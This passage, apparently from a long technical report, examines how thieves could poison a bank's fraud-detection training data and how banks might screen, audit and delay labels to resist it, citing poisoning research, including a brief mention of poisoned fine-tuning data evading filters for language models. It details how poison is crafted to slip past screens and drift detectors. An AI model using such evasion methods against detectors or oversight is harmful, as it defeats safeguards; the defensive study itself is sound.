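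These results are good, but the conditions favored the defender. The trusted set was as large as the training set (200 emails each, and 800 digits each), whereas a bank could check only a small part of its data. The attack also chose its points purely for damage, which tends to put them far from the rest of the data. When Paudice and colleagues instead flipped the labels of random genuine emails, the error with 20% poison was 18.0% without a screen and 14.9% with one, so the screen removed less than half of the damage. A missed fraud is more like these relabeled emails than a computed outlier, because its features are those of a real payment and only its label is wrong.

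Zeng and colleagues cite a test on insurance claims in which randomly flipping 5% of the labels cut a fraud detector's recall from 88% to 47%. Because the flips were random and a thief with a few accounts could produce only a far smaller share of wrong labels, the result is better evidence of the harm from careless labelling than from theft.

The trusted set must also be clean. Paudice and colleagues warn that an attacker who can tamper with this set can poison the screen itself. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites tests of five image defences that relied on a supposedly clean reference set, all of which collapsed when less than 1% of that set was poisoned. One of them performed worse than random guessing after a single bad image was included among 100. Simple distance rules may be less sensitive to this, because one missed fraud among thousands of checked payments hardly moves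 a centre or a percentile. But with k at 5, five missed frauds of one pattern would be enough for the nearest-neighbour rule to pass all later frauds that resemble them.

### Poison built to pass the screens

Koh and colleagues gave the attacker a more sensible aim, to do as much damage as possible while staying below the screens' thresholds. They trained linear classifiers on two sets of images and two of text. The attacker could add rows equal to 3% of the training set. The defender dropped the most unusual 5% of each class, more rows than the attacker had added. The researchers tested the five screens separately and counted an attack as successful only if it significantly raised the error against all of them.

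The poison raised a spam filter's test error from 3% to 24% on the Enron emails. For a model that classifies IMDB film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, it raised the error from 12% to 29%. Older attacks, which were designed without regard to screening, failed against the same defences.

The new attacks combine clusters with limits. A cluster defeats the nearest-neighbour rule as the six copies did. It also weakens the subspace rule, because enough rows in one place can make their own direction one of the data's main directions. It weakens the training-loss rule too, because a model that fits one row of a cluster fits all of them, so training is strongly pushed to fit the cluster. Afterwards the poisoned rows have a low loss, and some legitimate rows may have a higher one.

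Clustering the poisoned rows does not defeat the distance and slab rules, because 3% of the rows can't move a class centre far. But that stability also makes the centre predictable. An attacker who knows roughly where it lies can work out which region the screen will accept and put poisoned rows at the most harmful places inside it. Koh and colleagues found that limits calculated from the clean data alone were accurate enough for effective attacks. A trusted set would therefore help a bank's nearest-neighbour screen much more than its distance or slab screen.

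An attacker can also bunch the poisoned rows together without losing influence. Koh and colleagues prove this for two common linear classifiers when the region the screen accepts for each class is convex (it has no dents or holes). Under those conditions, two distinct rows, one for each label and repeated as often as necessary, can do whatever a more varied set of the same size could do. Deleting exact duplicates is a weak remedy because the attacker can add a little random variation to each copy.

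A bank can't expect the same error rates. This attacker knew all the training and test data and could set word counts almost at will, while a thief can't do that with aggregated features. Poisoning 3% of ten million monthly transfers would take 300,000 frauds, and that share is about 70 times the highest in the Politecnico simulations. The attack also aimed at general rather than targeted damage.

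The principle applies to fraud much better than the numbers do. A thief who finds a kind of transfer that works will tend to repeat it, which produces a cluster. His transfers also stay within normal limits, because the live detector stops those that don't, so he meets both conditions for passing a screen without calculating anything.

### Screens for a continuously updated detector

Some detectors learn from each new example as it arrives, so a screen has to accept or reject one row at a time. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, analysed this case for logistic regression. After each accepted row, the model's weights θ change as follows:

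θ<sub>new</sub> = θ − η∇ℓ(θ; x, y)

Here η is the step size and ∇ℓ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. If y is +1 for fraud and −1 for legitimate, the update adds a positive multiple of yx to the weights. This moves the weights towards the features of a fraudulent payment and away from those of a legitimate one. An attacker can use only the updates from transactions that pass the screen.

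A norm limit accepts any row with ‖x‖ no greater than some value R. Wang and colleagues prove that this always fails against an attacker who can insert rows freely. The limit caps how far each row can push the model but allows pushes in every direction, so the attacker can keep adding rows until the model is close to the one he wants. The number of rows he needs grows only with the logarithm of the precision he wants, so getting ten times closer to his target takes a fixed number of extra rows. A small R slows him down but also rejects honest data.

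The slab rule can be much stronger if its limits are tight enough that, along the line between the class centres, every accepted fraud lies on one side of zero and every accepted legitimate row lies on the other. Each accepted row, including an attacker's, then pushes the weights in the right direction along that line, and no number of accepted rows can push them back. If the accepted band for either class includes zero, this protection disappears and a simple attack succeeds quickly. The distance rule likewise fails once its threshold exceeds the distance from zero to the nearer class centre.

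This condition is hard to meet with fraud data. Engineers often rescale features so that zero represents the average row. Because nearly all payments are legitimate, zero is then very close to the legitimate centre and falls inside its band at any useful threshold. A bank that wanted the guarantee would have to place zero between the two centres and outside both bands. Even then, the slab rule would not limit changes at right angles to the line between the centres, which might be enough for a thief to get one kind of payment accepted.

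Wang and colleagues also considered an independent labeller, who assigns the label after the attacker has supplied the payment. This defence works if correctly labelled rows can never push the model towards the attacker's target, however the attacker chooses and combines them, and fails if some rows, with the labels they would receive, push the model directly towards it. The result is only theoretical, because they had no suitable labelling function for their datasets. At a bank, the labeller is not really independent, because most "legitimate" labels depend on the current detector having raised no alert.

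Whether an attacker can keep a model inaccurate for long depends on the task as well as the screen. Wang and colleagues show this with two invented tasks, both protected only by a norm limit and both with one poisoned row for every ten clean ones. The easy task has a single feature, whose sign gives the answer. Each clean row fully repairs the model, so the attacker can't cause errors on more than 10% of the clean rows. The hard task has 10,000 features, and each clean row carries information about only one of them. The attacker can almost certainly cause errors on at least half of the first million clean rows, because the poisoned rows damage the model faster than the clean rows repair it.

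Their experiments on real data followed the same pattern. With 10% of the stream poisoned, the error was lowest on a breast cancer dataset with nine features and highest on IMDB reviews, with two image datasets in between. The slab rule was the best defence overall. The lowest error mostly came from thresholds that discarded 10% or 30% of the clean rows.

Fraud detection is probably one of the harder cases. Detectors use many features, frauds overlap with honest payments, and banks confirm few frauds that the model could use to relearn a pattern. But poisoning 10% of the data would take far more transactions than a thief could supply, and honest data would quickly correct any damage among everyday payments.

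### Newer tests on tables, text and images

Transactions are rows in a table, so tests on tables are more relevant to banks than tests on images. *CatBack* (2025), a paper on planting hidden triggers in tabular data, reports tests of two common outlier detectors on data in which 2% of the rows were poisoned. One of them, isolation forest, looks for rows that a few random splits can separate from the others. It flagged 520 rows of a census table and 9,296 rows of a table on forest cover, but none of them was poisoned. Picking the same number of rows at random would have found about ten poisoned rows in the census table and nearly 190 in the other.

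The second detector, DBSCAN, marks rows that lie outside dense groups. In the census table it flagged 18% of the poisoned rows and 56% of the honest ones. It did slightly better on forest cover, where it flagged 23% of the poisoned rows and 14% of the honest ones. In three of the four tests, the poison looked more normal than the typical honest row. An attacker can achieve this by designing rows around a common pattern. A thief who copies a victim's habits does something similar, but with less control over the features.

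Filters for text have done little better. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested filters on 100 poisoned examples hidden among 5,040 genuine ones for training a language model. The best filter missed most of the poison and reached an F1 score of 0.378, where 1 would be perfect. Text filters judge wording and meaning, so this result has little direct bearing on payments. But it is consistent with a broad survey, *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), which concludes that poisoned data that looks statistically normal evades standard anomaly detectors.

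Screening can work very well when the defender knows the attack. Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025), in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, studied an attack that blends genuine examples of one class into new ones and gives them the other class's label. The poisoned examples lie close together, near the centre of the class opposite to their label. Two of the four defences tested rely on this pattern. One flags examples whose average distance to their neighbours is too small, the reverse of the usual nearest-neighbour rule, and the other flags examples too close to the centre of the opposite class. Both found every poisoned image in two standard datasets with no false alarms. A third defence, which compares the labels of nearer and more distant neighbours, found nearly all the poisoned images, but about 40% of the images it flagged were clean.

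The perfect scores come from favourable tests. Poison made up 20% of the data, the researchers chose the thresholds that gave the best accuracy on that data, and the attacker did not adapt. Payments would also be harder to screen, because rent, salaries and subscriptions produce dense clusters of near-identical honest rows, and a rule that flags rows for being close together would flag many of them. It makes more sense to check rows labelled legitimate that lie near the centre of confirmed frauds. In the worked example, a typical honest transfer is 5 from the fraud centre, but the €400 theft and the deposit on a flat are both 3.2 away, so this distance alone cannot separate them.

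### When a screen does more harm than good

A screen that misses the poisoned rows still deletes clean ones, and the model can end up worse than it would have been without screening. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) found this repeatedly in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*. Their models predict a number, such as the interest rate on a Lending Club loan, rather than classifying cases as fraudulent or legitimate. The attacker balances damage against the risk of detection and can give more weight to either.

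They first tested three established defences. TRIM repeatedly fits the model and keeps the rows with the smallest errors, SEVER removes rows with unusually large influence on the model, and Huber regression reduces the influence of large errors. When the attacker prioritised stealth, most of these defences produced larger errors than an unprotected model. In a small artificial example, TRIM rejected several genuine points and none of the poisoned ones. The poisoned points had already shifted the fitted line towards them, so genuine points at the edges had larger errors.

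Their own defence, BayesClean, judges each row against the model's uncertainty. It fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives every prediction a variance as well as a value:

σ² = s² + xᵀΣx

The term s² is the noise in the data, and xᵀΣx reflects how unsure the model is about its weights for a row with features x. BayesClean keeps rows that lie within a set number of standard deviations σ of the prediction. It rejects those far outside and flags those in between for inspection, though in the experiments it rejected the flagged rows too. Poison that doesn't fit the genuine pattern raises s², which widens the accepted range, so the screen deletes rows less readily when the model is a poor guide to which rows are bad. BayesClean needs no trusted set and, unlike many rival methods, no estimate of how much poison there is.

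BayesClean beat most of the other defences when poison made up more than about 20% to 30% of the data, including when the attacker was stealthy. At lower shares it performed roughly as well as they did, which makes it less attractive to a bank, where poison is a tiny fraction of all payments. The researchers also did not test it on classification, where a label is either right or wrong and a row has no numerical error of the same kind. Their negative result is more useful to banks, since it is a reason not to delete a fixed share of the data every month as a precaution. A bank should at least compare the screened model with an unscreened one on trusted data before using the screened model.

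### Searching for more of a known fraud

A bank that has already found some of the poison can look for rows that resemble it. Han and colleagues tested this on images with a reference set of only 22 checked examples, 20 of them clean and two known to be poisoned. Their method, SAGE, gives each unchecked image a score between 0 and 1:

score = Σ e<sup>τ·sim</sup> g / Σ e<sup>τ·sim</sup>

The sums run over the checked examples. For each one, g is 1 if it is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, sim is its similarity to the unchecked image, and τ controls how strongly the closest matches count. SAGE removes an image if its score is 0.5 or more. On a set of 50,000 images with 500 poisoned ones, it found an average of more than 480 poisoned images in each of nine tests, while removing at most 2% of the data. Another method, which used no checked examples, removed about 40% of the images in some tests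 and found fewer than 100 of the poisoned ones.

SAGE did worse on a second, more varied set of images, finding about half of the poisoned ones. It also needed clean examples from every class. When the researchers picked these at random without balancing the classes, SAGE wrongly removed several times as many clean images. The bank's equivalent would be to include checked payments from many kinds of customer, so that unusual but honest payments can be compared with similar honest ones.

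Banks identify some poisoned transactions in their ordinary work, whenever an investigation exposes earlier thefts that the detector missed. Searching the training data for similar transactions is more promising than screening for anomalies in general, though a thief who varies his transfers would be harder to find this way, and no one has published a test of this approach on payments.

Automatic deletion would still be wasteful because fraud is rare. SAGE wrongly removed between about 0.5% and 1% of the clean images in the main tests. At that rate, a bank looking for 20 missed frauds among ten million transfers would delete between 50,000 and 100,000 honest ones. Ranking the transfers would be more practical. Investigators could check the few hundred most similar to a fraud they have just confirmed, and correct the labels of any frauds they find.

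## Which labels can a bank trust, and how long should it wait for them?

A missed fraud like the €400 transfer looks like an ordinary payment, and only its label is wrong. A bank that checks the label can therefore correct the error and keep the row as a new example of fraud.

Investigators provide the best labels, but only for a few payments. For the rest, the bank depends on customers to complain. In recent data from one payments company, about 86% of the known fraud reports arrived within 60 days of the payment. Waiting longer corrects few more labels, and waiting does not help with frauds that nobody reports.

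### Where labels come from

Investigators' labels arrive quickly but are sometimes wrong, because a deceived customer may vouch for a fraudulent payment. Electricity meter inspections have a similar problem. *The Challenge of Non-Technical Loss Detection using Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 survey of electricity theft, reports that some fraudsters are labelled honest, and suggests bribery, threats against the technician and well-hidden fraud as possible reasons.

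According to *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020), most fraud labels for card payments start with a chargeback, which is a cardholder's request to reverse the payment. These labels can be wrong because some cardholders never notice a fraud, and others ask for their money back for reasons unrelated to fraud, such as a parcel that never came.

Chargebacks are also slow. *TRIDENT-Seq* (2026), a paper on a fraud model at the payments company Ant International, gives the delays for payments made in April and May 2026. Of the fraud labels that arrived by late October, 65.5% came within 30 days of the payment, 85.7% within 60, 93.9% within 90 and 98.3% within 120. These percentages leave out frauds that nobody had reported by then, and there can be many. In one of the two cases in *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026), the labels were only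 about 10% complete. That case concerned abuse of an online platform, so the share for stolen bank transfers may be very different.

The most common label is "legitimate" because nobody complained, and it is also the weakest. *TRIDENT-Seq* describes "account warming", in which a criminal builds up routine-looking payments before misusing an account. If the criminal opened the account, there is no other account holder to complain, so the payments will stay undisputed however long the bank waits.

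### Quick labels and slow labels

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tested how to combine investigators' labels with labels that arrive later. They used about 77 million online card payments by European cardholders, 21.8 million from 2013–14 and 54.8 million from 2014–15. They assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day and that all other labels arrived after a week.

Their method trains two models. One learns only from the last 15 days of investigators' labels, and the other learns from eight days of older payments whose labels have all arrived. The system averages the two fraud scores and sends the riskiest cards to the investigators. The table shows the average number of fraudulent cards among the 100 checked each day.

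| Training data | 2013–14 | 2014–15 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two separate models, averaged | 35 | 37 |
| Investigators' labels only | 32 | 32 |
| All of the past week's payments, labelled at once (an ideal) | 25 | 30 |
| Both kinds of label in one model | 22 | 25 |
| Slow labels only | 21 | 25 |

Pooling the labels did little better than using the slow ones alone, probably because the roughly 185,000 payments a day far outnumbered the few that investigators had checked. The model trained on investigators' labels found more frauds among the top 100 cards, but it was the worst at ranking payments in general. It had learned from suspicious payments and seen few ordinary ones.

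The researchers tried to correct this bias by giving less weight to payments more likely to be checked. The number of fraudulent cards found fell from 32 to 25 in the first dataset and to 26 in the second. A payment's chance of being checked rises with its fraud score, so the correction gave less weight to the examples most useful for finding fraud.

Poisoned labels can still hide a theft when the two models are trained separately, even if they enter only one model's training data. These labels come from missed frauds that were marked genuine because nobody disputed them. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues note that, with so many payments a day, only those that both models score very highly lead to alerts. If both give a theft 0.95, its average is 0.95. If poisoned labels lower the slow model's score to 0.60, the average drops to about 0.78, and the theft may no longer rank among the top 100. A bank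 could instead send investigators some payments on which the two models disagree sharply. The researchers did not test poisoning, and they treated undisputed payments as genuine in both training and evaluation.

### A 60-day hold

A bank can keep recent undisputed payments out of training until customers have had time to report them. Suppose its detector misses 120 frauds in a month. Customers will eventually report 100 of them and never notice the other 20. If reports arrive at the pace in *TRIDENT-Seq*, different holding periods give these results:

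| Hold | Reported before training | Reported later | Never reported | Wrong labels at entry |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| 30 days | 66 | 34 | 20 | 54 |
| 60 days | 86 | 14 | 20 | 34 |
| 90 days | 94 | 6 | 20 | 26 |
| 120 days | 98 | 2 | 20 | 22 |

A 60-day hold prevents 86 of the 120 errors. Extending the hold to 90 days would prevent only eight more. If the bank corrects old rows whenever a report arrives, the next retraining will also use the right labels for the 14 frauds reported after day 60. The 20 unreported frauds stay in the data labelled as legitimate payments.

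How much the hold delays learning about new fraud depends on which payments it covers. Suppose a new kind of theft begins on 1 March and investigators confirm the first case the next day. If the hold covers every payment, the detector can't learn from that case until the end of April. The bank can avoid most of this delay by holding only payments that count as legitimate by default and adding confirmed frauds to the training data at once. Holding thefts that nobody has noticed yet does no harm, because the detector would otherwise have learned to treat them as legitimate.

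Honest customers bear more of the harm from waiting for labels. If a new instalment service opens in March, the detector may treat its payments as unusual, and will have few labelled examples of them before May. Mixing new frauds with old legitimate payments also creates misleading patterns. If every payment from a newly released phone in the training data is a fraud, the detector may learn to treat the phone itself as a sign of fraud. Adding recent payments that investigators have cleared would help to correct this, as would training a separate model on recent labels.

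*FPR Estimation for Fraud Detection in the Presence of Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2023) also warns that using only aged data can discard valuable evidence about current fraud. The card experiments give a rough idea of the loss. With a 15-day delay, the model trained on slow labels found 24 fraudulent cards per 100 checked in both datasets, while a model that the researchers never updated found 20 in the first and 23 in the second. With a 60-day delay, the result would probably fall between these, so moving from 15 days to 60 might have reduced the number found by one to four per 100. Criminals may change their methods faster now than they did in 2013–15, and *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out that banks' own testing further delays the release of a new model.

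### Three ways to audit labels

A label audit looks for rows whose labels disagree with other evidence, and it can catch some errors that customers never report. Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, let each row's neighbours vote on its label:

1. Find the *k* training rows most similar to the row in question.
2. Find their most common label and the share of them that carry it.
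3. If that share is at least a chosen threshold, between 50% and 100%, give the row that label. Otherwise leave it alone.
4. Repeat, if desired, until no labels change.

They tested this on tumour measurements, handwritten digits and spam, with only 100 training examples at a time. The attacker reversed the 20% of labels whose reversal would do the most harm. This multiplied a linear classifier's error by 2.8 on the tumour data, 6.0 on the digits and 4.5 on the spam. After relabelling, the error was close to its original level on the tumour and spam data and slightly higher on the digits. Relabelling also raised the error slightly when there was no attack. The defender needed a trusted set to choose *k*.

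Those datasets contained roughly similar numbers of each class. Paudice and colleagues expected relabelling errors to affect both classes about equally, which would not happen in fraud data. Most of the neighbours of the €400 theft are legitimate payments, so the vote would leave its false label in place. A fraud confirmed by an investigator might also have nine legitimate payments among its ten neighbours, and the method would relabel it as legitimate. A bank would have to forbid changes to confirmed labels and use the vote only to choose payments for review.

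Cross-validated confidence checks, such as the widely used Confident Learning, compare each row's label with the fraud score from a model that did not train on that row. The bank divides its data into, say, five parts, trains on four and scores the fifth, and repeats this until it has scored every row. It then calculates the average fraud score of rows labelled "fraud". If that average is 0.70, a row labelled "legitimate" that scores 0.85 is suspect.

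This prevents a model from memorising the label it is checking, but similar rows still influence it. If the data contain 20 missed frauds of one pattern, spread evenly over the five parts, each model trains on 16 of them and learns that such payments are legitimate before it scores the other four. Keeping all payments to the same payee in one part would help when the thefts share a payee.

Another approach starts from a few labels that the bank knows to be right. Zhang, Zhu and Wright (2018), in *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items*, look for the smallest set of label changes that would make the retrained model classify the trusted items correctly. Their method, DUTI, chooses new labels to minimise

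(1/m) Σ c<sub>i</sub> ℓ(trusted item i) + (1/n) Σ ℓ(training row j) + (γ/n) Σ (1 − δ<sub>j</sub>)

Here m is the number of trusted items, n is the number of training rows, and c<sub>i</sub> is the expert's confidence in a trusted label. The first two terms measure the retrained model's errors on the trusted items and on the training rows with their new labels. In the last term, δ<sub>j</sub> is 1 if row j keeps its old label and 0 if it loses it completely, so a larger γ penalizes label changes more. DUTI starts with γ just low enough to allow some change and halves it in each round. Rows whose labels change early are the strongest suspects. DUTI stops once it has flagged more rows than the expert agreed to check.

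DUTI suits a bank that has just discovered one missed fraud. The bank could make the €400 theft a trusted item, labelled "fraud", and use DUTI to find which other labels must change for the detector to recognise it. Earlier thefts of the same pattern would be likely candidates. DUTI looks for the rows responsible for the mistake, rather than for similar payments.

The method would be hard to use on a full transaction history, however. It works only with smooth models, which rules out the random forests and XGBoost models that many banks use. Zhang and colleagues tested it with models that compare every training row with every other, which would mean 100 trillion pairs for ten million transfers. They also had to simulate labelling errors, because they knew of no public dataset that recorded real ones.

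### Why the detector should not audit itself

A detector trained on a false label is unreliable for checking that label. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) measured this in an image classifier with a backdoor, a planted weakness that appears only when an input carries a trigger, here a faint wave pattern. The attacker changed 1,500 of the 50,000 training labels but none of the images. The resulting model classified 99.7% of trucks carrying the pattern as deer.

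The researchers then ran the same nearest-neighbour audit on image features from different models. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that a wrong label looks more suspicious than a right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In an attack that mislabelled dogs as cats, the audit scored 0.546 with the poisoned model's own internal features. It scored 0.967 with features from DINOv2, a public image model that had never seen the labels, and 0.995 with features from a network of the same design as the poisoned one but trained on correct labels. The design was therefore sound, but training on false labels had spoiled the features by teaching the network to place the mislabelled dogs among the cats.

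The most effective audit compared each image with the centre of every class in the DINOv2 features, then deleted images that fitted another class better than their labelled class. On the truck attack, it removed 2,981 images, about 6%, and the retrained model's error on triggered trucks fell from 99.7% to 0.2%. SPECTRE, an established defence that searches the poisoned model's features, reduced the error to 1.0% but deleted 10,000 images. On the dog attack, the audit cut the attack's success rate from 94.7% to 24.3%, while SPECTRE cut it to 51.3%.

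A higher detection score did not guarantee a safer model. On the dog attack, Confident Learning had a slightly higher AUROC than the class-centre audit (0.959 against 0.951). But when each method deleted 2,728 images, the attack still worked 67.3% of the time after Confident Learning, compared with 25.7% after the class-centre audit. AUROC averages over the whole ranking, while deletion removes only the images ranked most suspicious.

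The class-centre audit was also easy to evade. It found only 1.4% of the labels that the attacker chose with that audit in mind. The neighbour vote found 58.5% of the same labels, but switching to it didn't clearly make the retrained model safer.

There is no public equivalent of DINOv2 for payments. The closest recent model is in *TRIDENT-Seq*, and it first learns from customers' payment histories without fraud labels. Its features grouped histories with rapid changes of card or device, but they also grouped frauds with legitimate histories that looked similar. Nobody has published a test of such features for auditing labels.

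Even independent features may not be enough. For several pairs of image classes, Dey and Islam counted the images that an attacker could relabel while at least half of their neighbours still agreed with the new label. They found none among trucks relabelled as deer, and the audit removed that attack. They found 265 among relabelled dogs and between 72 and 82 in each of two other pairs, and in all three cases about a quarter of the attack survived. Missed frauds are probably more like the dogs than the trucks, since they passed the detector by looking like honest payments.

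### False reports of fraud

An attacker can also mislabel honest payments as fraud, so that the next detector blocks ordinary customers. Lunghi and colleagues describe using false alarms to disrupt a service as a separate threat from getting fraud accepted. For example, a shop's competitor might pay people to buy from the shop and then dispute the payments.

In random forests like those of Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, a false report can have far more influence than a missed fraud, because every tree trains on all the payments labelled as fraud but only a small sample of those labelled legitimate. Suppose a bank has 200 confirmed frauds among ten million payments and attackers add 20 false disputes against one shop. Each tree then trains on all 220 fraud labels and a sample of 220 legitimate payments. If the shop receives 5,000 honest payments a month, the sample includes on average only 0.11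 of them, so most trees would train on 20 "frauds" at the shop and none of its honest sales.

This is a problem for a bank that exempts fraud reports from its holding period. The bank could add only the cases that investigators have confirmed and hold unverified disputes until it has decided them. It could also limit how many disputes about one shop enter a single retraining. However, thieves who steal card details from a shop's website can cause a burst of genuine disputes about that shop, and the limit would make the detector learn about the theft more slowly.

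Banks can create the same kind of error without an attacker. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) describes systems that reuse the payments they block as examples of fraud without ever verifying them, so the next model learns to repeat the false alarms. In a simulation of this practice, label errors accumulated over successive retrainings, and gaps in false-positive rates between customer groups tended to widen. A bank can avoid many of these errors by calling customers about blocked payments.

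### Checking accepted payments at random

Every source so far depends on the detector's suspicion or on somebody's complaint. A bank can get labels that depend on neither by asking customers about a random sample of accepted payments. This is the closest practical equivalent to the independent labeller in the theorem on online learning, though a deceived customer can still give the wrong answer.

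Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, works out how much such checks can prove. If none of n randomly chosen payments is a fraud, the bank can rule out a fraud rate above α, with a chance δ of being wrong, once n reaches

n = ln δ / ln(1 − α)

With δ at 5%, a bank needs 2,995 clean checks to show that fraud is below 0.1% of accepted payments. It needs about 150,000 to show that fraud is below 0.002%, the European rate for reported fraud in credit transfers.

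Old checks also provide little evidence about new payments unless the bank assumes a limit on how fast fraud can change. Deng proves this by imagining two banks with identical records up to today. At one bank, all the recent unchecked payments that the system accepted are honest, and at the other they are all fraudulent. No calculation from the records can distinguish the two banks. A bank therefore has to set an allowance for change in advance, and the allowance grows with the age of the checks.

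Random checks across all transfers are a poor way to find individual poisoned rows. If 20 missed frauds lie among ten million transfers each month, 10,000 checks a month will find one about every 50 months. Checking payments just below the alert threshold works better. If 15 of the 20 are among the 100,000 payments nearest the threshold, 2,000 random checks a month within that group will find one about every three months. The bank must record each payment's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly, or it will overestimate fraud among all accepted payments.

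These checks need their own budget. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues warn that investigators would ignore requests to check payments that are probably genuine, because each check would take time away from a more suspicious case.

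## How can a bank tell a poisoned batch from a real change in customers' behaviour?

A bank usually can't tell from the data alone. Statistical tests can show that this week's payments differ from last week's, but a holiday, a new payment product and an attack can all produce the same difference. To find the cause, someone has to look at which payments changed and check some of their labels. Comparing each batch (the payments added at one retraining) with a fixed, trusted baseline makes slow attacks easier to notice. Comparing detectors trained with and without a batch measures harm more directly, but an average result can hide harm to a few customers.

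### What drift detectors compare

*Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) describes concept drift as a change in p(x, y), how often each combination of features x and label y occurs. Real drift changes p(y | x), the chance that a payment with given features is fraud. For example, criminals may start using a payment app they had previously ignored. Virtual drift changes only p(x), the mix of payments, as Christmas shopping does if each kind of payment stays as risky as before.

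When a bank misses fraud, its records look as if transactions have become safer. Suppose a bank handles 100 transfers of some risky kind each week and knows that 10 of them are frauds. If a thief adds 20 fraudulent transfers that nobody notices, the recorded fraud rate falls from 10% to 8.3%. The rate would fall by the same amount if a new instalment service brought in 20 honest transfers of the same kind.

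Drift detectors are programs that look for such changes. Some track the model's error rate, or the gap between one error and the next. Others test whether averages or distributions differ between an older and a newer window of data. Some use both features and labels.

Tracking the model's errors works badly for missed frauds, as does screening by training loss, because their false "legitimate" labels agree with the model's scores. Comparing new inputs with earlier ones needs no labels, so it can start at once, but it also reacts to harmless changes.

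The usual response to a drift alarm is also wrong for a poisoned batch. As Korycki and Krawczyk explain, a typical drift detector first gives a warning and starts to store recent examples. If the change continues, the system replaces the old model with one trained on those examples. With a poisoned batch, the new model would be trained on the attacker's data, as the attacker intended. A bank that already retrains on a schedule can instead use the alarm as a reason to hold the batch back.

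### Alarms without a cause

Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, counted drift alarms under poisoning, using network traffic from internet-connected devices rather than payments. They trained five classifiers on clean data, then on data with 40% or all of the labels changed. The number of alarms was a poor guide to the amount of poison. A simple decision tree produced 13 alarms with clean data, 13 with 40% of the labels changed and 10 with all of them changed. For an adaptive random forest, the counts were 13, 3 and 10. Poisoning increased the number of alarms for only two of the five classifiers.

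The researchers also looked for alarms that coincided with altered rows. They found none in the tests with changed labels, and one out of 24 in a test that added noise to the features. This measure is hard to interpret because there were no matches even when every training label was wrong, so the alarms probably came from rows outside the training data. But the alarm counts alone support the researchers' warning that an alarm does not prove poisoning.

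A bank has information that a drift detector lacks. Holidays recur, so the bank can compare December's transactions with those from the previous December. It knows when it launched a product and can usually identify the product's payments. A change confined to a few payee accounts is more suspicious than one spread over thousands of customers.

Korycki and Krawczyk also suggest that real drift becomes steadily more common, while attacks tend to come and go and make up a small part of the data. This would be an unreliable rule for a bank, because an honest new service also starts small, and a thief's transfers look like a lasting trend if they gradually increase in number or size.

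### Slow escalation

An attacker can avoid sudden changes by making each batch only slightly different from the last. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues tested this in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), using data from Abilene, a backbone network with 12 hubs. The anomaly detector learned the few main patterns in how normal traffic varied and flagged traffic that departed from them. The simulated attacker added junk traffic to the training data so the detector would later miss a flood of traffic meant to overwhelm part of the network.

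The clean detector missed 4% of these floods. When the attacker raised traffic on the affected links by an average of 10% for one week, the next detector missed 24%. When the attacker instead raised traffic by 5% each week for three weeks, the miss rate reached 50%. The total increase was at most about 16%, but no single week looked very different from the one before. Each retrained detector treated the slightly heavier traffic as normal, which made the next increase harder to detect.

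Some detectors are harder to mislead. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) defended this kind of detector by finding the main patterns with a method that is less sensitive to extreme traffic. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) found that poisoning could hide some attacks from retrained neural detectors for industrial plants, but they judged these detectors more robust than those in other fields.

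The choice of comparison matters. Suppose a bank tracks customers' first transfers to new payees in one region, about 1,000 a week. These transfers averaged €200 in a period whose labels the bank has checked, and it investigates any change in the average of more than 10%. A gang then starts stealing €1,000 at a time, and its undetected thefts raise the average by 4% a week.

| Week | Average transfer | Change from last week | Change from trusted baseline |
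|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | €208 | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | €216 | 4% | 8% |
| 3 | €225 | 4% | 12% |
| 4 | €234 | 4% | 17% |
| 8 | €274 | 4% | 37% |

Comparing each week with the week before never raises an alarm, but comparing it with the baseline raises one in week 3. By then the gang is making about 32 thefts a week. Deng's formula for random checks implies that about 95 calls to these customers would have a 95% chance of reaching at least one victim. Starting with the largest transfers should take far fewer calls.

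The size of the group matters as much as the baseline. If the bank had pooled 100,000 transfers, the same 32 thefts would have raised the average by only about 26 cents, too little to trigger an alarm in either comparison.

A fixed baseline also goes out of date. If honest transfers grow by 1% a month, they pass the 10% limit in the tenth month. The bank then needs a new baseline, but if it uses last month's data, it accepts any shift an attacker has already caused. It would have to build the new baseline from recent payments whose labels someone has checked.

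### How far can a small share of the data move a boundary?

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) derives mathematical limits on slow poisoning for a detector that, much like the distance screen, flags anything more than a distance r from the centre of its training data. Each accepted example shifts the centre slightly. The attacker's best strategy is to keep placing examples at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction he wants the centre to move.

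How far the attacker can move the centre depends on which training examples the detector keeps. In the table, n is the number of training examples at the start, i is the number of bad examples the attacker adds, and distances are in multiples of r.

| Training data | Largest shift after i bad examples |
|---|---|
| Everything since the start | ln(1 + i/n) |
| A window of fixed size n | i/n |

With 1,000 examples at the start, moving the centre by 3r takes about 19,000 poisoned examples if the detector keeps all its data, but only 3,000 if it uses a fixed window. Forgetting old data lets a detector follow changes in customers' habits, but it also makes the detector easier for an attacker to move.

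These figures assume that the attacker supplies all the new data. If he supplies only a share ν of it, honest examples keep pulling the centre back. Once the centre has moved by D radii, a bad example pushes it outwards by r/n, and an honest one pulls it back by an average of Dr/n. The two effects balance when ν = (1 − ν)D, so the expected shift can never exceed

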